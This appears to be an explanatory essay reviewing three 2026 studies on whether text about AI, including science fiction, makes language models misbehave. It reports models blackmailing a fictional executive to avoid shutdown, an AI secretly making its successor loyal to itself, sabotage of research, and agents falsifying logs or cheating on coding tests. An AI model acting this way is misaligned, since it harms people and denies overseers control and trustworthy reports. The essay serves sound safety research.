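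2. To predict text well, the model has to learn what different characters tend to do. It learns that detectives ask questions and that pirates look for treasure.
3. Developers later instruct the model to act as an AI assistant, and it draws on what it has learned about AIs.
4. If the AIs it has read about usually lie or seize power when somebody threatens to switch them off, the model may do the same in a similar situation.

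The model only has to treat HAL's and Skynet's behaviour as typical of an AI. It can do this without treating the stories as true, and without having HAL's conflicting orders or Skynet's wish to defend itself. In the coin experiment, by contrast, the unwanted goal came from the rewards, not from anything the agent had read.

Post-training should make this less likely. In this later stage, developers use examples, feedback and rewards to teach the model how to behave, and they may correct what it learned about AIs from its earlier training text. The important question is whether any effect of that text remains after post-training.

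Three studies published in 2026 tested parts of this hypothesis. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues built small models from scratch to control all of the models' training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to correct a known fault in Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat the first study's results with a more capable model. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training.

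| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Four main models with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters each | Mostly versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | A model similar to o4-mini |
| Change to its reading | Added documents about good or bad AIs, or removed most text about AI | Added documents about Claude's intended values and stories of well-behaved AIs | Added about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad documents |
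| Training afterwards | Chat and safety training | Chat examples, followed in some runs by safety training with rewards | Reasoning training, mainly in maths and coding, without safety training |
| Tests | Choices between two written answers | Simulated dilemmas, including one about blackmail | Multiple-choice questions, chats and tasks for agents |

### Four models with different reading

Tice and colleagues tested their models with 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad course of action. One question comes from *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 plans to make its successor serve its own goals. The model has to design its successor, and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own.

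For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had other AI systems write documents about AIs in similar situations. Some were written as research papers or news articles, and others as science fiction passages or film plot summaries. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text for two of the models. The researchers had none written for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so they could check whether any effect carried over to unfamiliar situations.

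The table gives the percentage of bad choices. In the last column, the models had received safety training and been told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they answered the questions that had matching documents.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
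| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Documents about good AIs had the clearest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Documents about bad AIs had much less effect, raising the share of bad choices by six percentage points on the matching questions and by almost none on the rest. After safety training, the model whose training had included bad-AI documents throughout made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that safety training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

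The timing also mattered. When the researchers added the bad-AI documents only towards the end of the model's basic training, it chose badly on 67 to 74 per cent of the matching questions and at least 60 per cent of the textbook ones. Safety training reduced the rate on the matching questions to about 42 or 43 per cent, which was still worse than the ordinary model's 34. Text about bad AIs can therefore make a model's answers worse, but not in every case.

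The 45 per cent for ordinary training text is less alarming than it looks, because a model that answered at random would score 50. Small models also tend to favour an answer because of its position. To allow for this, the researchers put the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score exactly 50 per cent. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest position preference, which may account for some of the gap between it and the others. Each model was trained only once, because a run cost about $35,000, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs.

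The experiment shows even less about fiction. The filter removed science fiction characters such as HAL, but it also removed news and research about AI, so the improvement from 45 to 31 per cent could have come from removing any of these. In a separate test, Tice and colleagues used only stories with good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than the documents written for the test questions. This may be because most of a novel describes scenery and other characters, and an AI companion in such a story seldom has to decide whether to deceive its developers. If so, stories about bad AIs may also have a weak effect, although the researchers didn't test that.

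### The blackmail test

Anthropic's test is set in an invented company, Summit Bridge. An AI with access to the company's email discovers that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so just as often, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek in about 80 per cent. The test gave the models a goal, a threat and something to use as blackmail, so these figures don't show how often they would blackmail people in ordinary use.

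Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded something like blackmail, or training in other abilities might have had a bad side effect. They favour the third explanation, that the safety training had gaps. It consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the test the model had to act by sending emails. In a situation its safety training didn't cover, Claude may have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. They write that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

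Some evidence suggests that the model fell back on earlier expectations of how AIs behave. In a related test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It apparently expected worse behaviour from AIs in general than from the character Anthropic had trained it to be. Misbehaviour also became less common during later training with rewards, even in a model that had received none of the new documents, which is hard to explain if the rewards had caused the misbehaviour.

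The researchers then tried to change the model's expectations. They used AI systems to write documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. They also generated stories about AIs that behave well and explain their reasons. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI stayed calm or set reasonable limits. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by between a quarter and two thirds compared with the documents alone.

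The rate is still 19 per cent, but Kutasov and colleagues expect more documents to lower it further. The improvement from the constitution documents also persisted through later training with rewards. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

Training the model on examples of good behaviour worked better when the examples included the reasons for it. The researchers trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations very similar to those in three tests. Claude's average rate of misbehaviour on those tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

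### A more capable model

OpenAI trained one copy of its model on documents about good AIs, another on documents about bad ones, and a third on neither. It then gave all three the same reasoning training. On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the good-AI copy did best and the bad-AI copy worst, as the hypothesis predicts. Compared with the original study, though, the gaps were smaller and all three copies gave a much higher share of good answers.

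The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic chat tests. The good-AI copy did better on a version of the blackmail test and the bad-AI copy did better on questions about difficult moral trade-offs, but they did about equally well on the rest. Both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may make a model pay more attention to it, whether the AIs in the documents behave well or badly.

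In the agent tests, the models had opportunities to break rules secretly or to cheat on programming problems they couldn't solve honestly. The three copies did not differ significantly on average. The good-AI copy was the best at avoiding some kinds of misconduct, such as falsifying logs, but the worst in a test that involved checking long documents. OpenAI concludes that the effect of the documents tends to disappear after reasoning training.

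This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's result. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and acknowledges that safety training might have strengthened or weakened that effect. It also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That seems unlikely, since Kutasov and colleagues got a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, though with a different model and different tests. The content of the documents may matter more. Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI choosing between two actions, while Anthropic's describe a whole character and the reasons behind its decisions.

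### Did fiction cause the blackmail?

The Next Web reported in a headline that, according to Anthropic, Claude had learned to blackmail from stories about evil AI. The article quotes the company's researchers as saying they believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". If the quotation is accurate, Anthropic encouraged the headline. But internet text includes forum posts, news and research papers as well as stories, and the researchers' belief does not prove the source. The article later calls the explanation plausible and says it is harder to know whether it is complete.

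On 3 October 2026, the news site Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause of the blackmail. The corrected version says that Anthropic's researchers favoured gaps in safety training as the explanation and did not isolate novels or online writers as the cause. It also notes that the 96 per cent rate applied to one artificial situation, and that later models may have been trained on descriptions of the test. Their near-perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

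We can't infer the cause of a fault from what corrects it. If driving lessons stop a young man from crashing, that doesn't show he learned to crash from films with car chases. He may never have learned to drive properly. Similarly, stories about good AIs could have taught Claude something it lacked, whatever it had read about bad ones.

The success of good stories in reducing misbehaviour does not prove that bad stories caused it. In another of Anthropic's remedies, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations, which contained no stories about AIs in danger, reduced misbehaviour almost to zero. By the same reasoning, this result would prove that bad advice had caused the misbehaviour.

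Some models also gave reasons for blackmail that they could have reached without fiction. One model, whose goal was to serve American interests, reasoned that it couldn't do so after being shut down. Omohundro made the same argument about his chess-playing robot. The model might have worked out the argument from the goal in its instructions, learned it from papers such as Omohundro's, or copied it from a novel. It might also have learned blackmail from crime fiction about human blackmailers.

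A direct test would remove only science fiction from a model's training text and check whether the model still used blackmail. None of the three studies did this. Tice and colleagues came closest, but they also removed other text about AI, and their models were too weak for realistic tests. OpenAI's bad-AI copy did no worse on the blackmail test than the copy without extra documents, which counts slightly against fiction as the cause. But both copies had already been trained on a great deal of internet text, so stories about rogue AI might have done any harm before the experiment began.

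The hypothesis that such stories contributed is still reasonable. Tice and colleagues showed that text about bad AIs can make a small model choose worse answers, and Claude behaved worse under another name. The evidence suggests that text about AI affects some models in some tests, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from fiction.

### Should writers or developers respond?

Some people want more varied stories about AI. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) quotes the hope that more diverse AI narratives could influence research and "the language and data that feeds into actual AI systems". The Royal Society also wanted a wider range of stories and authors, mainly for the sake of public debate. Variety would give readers something to compare with the Terminator, and writers could provide it without giving up any subject.

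It is much harder to justify asking writers to avoid rogue machines. The Royal Society holds that controlling public narratives is neither achievable nor desirable. Stories need conflict, and a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot. Film studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Frightening stories can be useful too. Williamson described machines that protected people too well years before researchers wrote about the problem. If writers avoided such subjects for the sake of language models, human readers would lose those warnings.

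An individual writer would also have little influence on a model. When Tice and colleagues added documents about good or bad AIs throughout a model's pretraining, they used about 5 billion tokens, roughly the length of 40,000 novels of 100,000 words each. Developers can have AI systems write that much, and they decide what a model is trained on and when. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has used its methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about good AIs late in training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Their models lost an average of two to four percentage points in tests of general ability.

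Developers could instead remove the bad stories, but in Tice and colleagues' experiment this worked less well than adding good documents. Many of the good documents described an AI that considered misbehaving and decided against it. A model that has never read about deceptive AI has no such example to follow, and would presumably be less useful to researchers who want help detecting deception. Tice and colleagues still see a case for removing some material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because it could help a model work out when someone is watching.

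If good documents improve behaviour, developers have a reason to use them whether or not fiction caused the fault. The main doubt is how deep the improvement goes. OpenAI warns that such documents might make a model better at recognising tests rather than better behaved. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model may learn what a good AI would say without fully adopting those views as its own.
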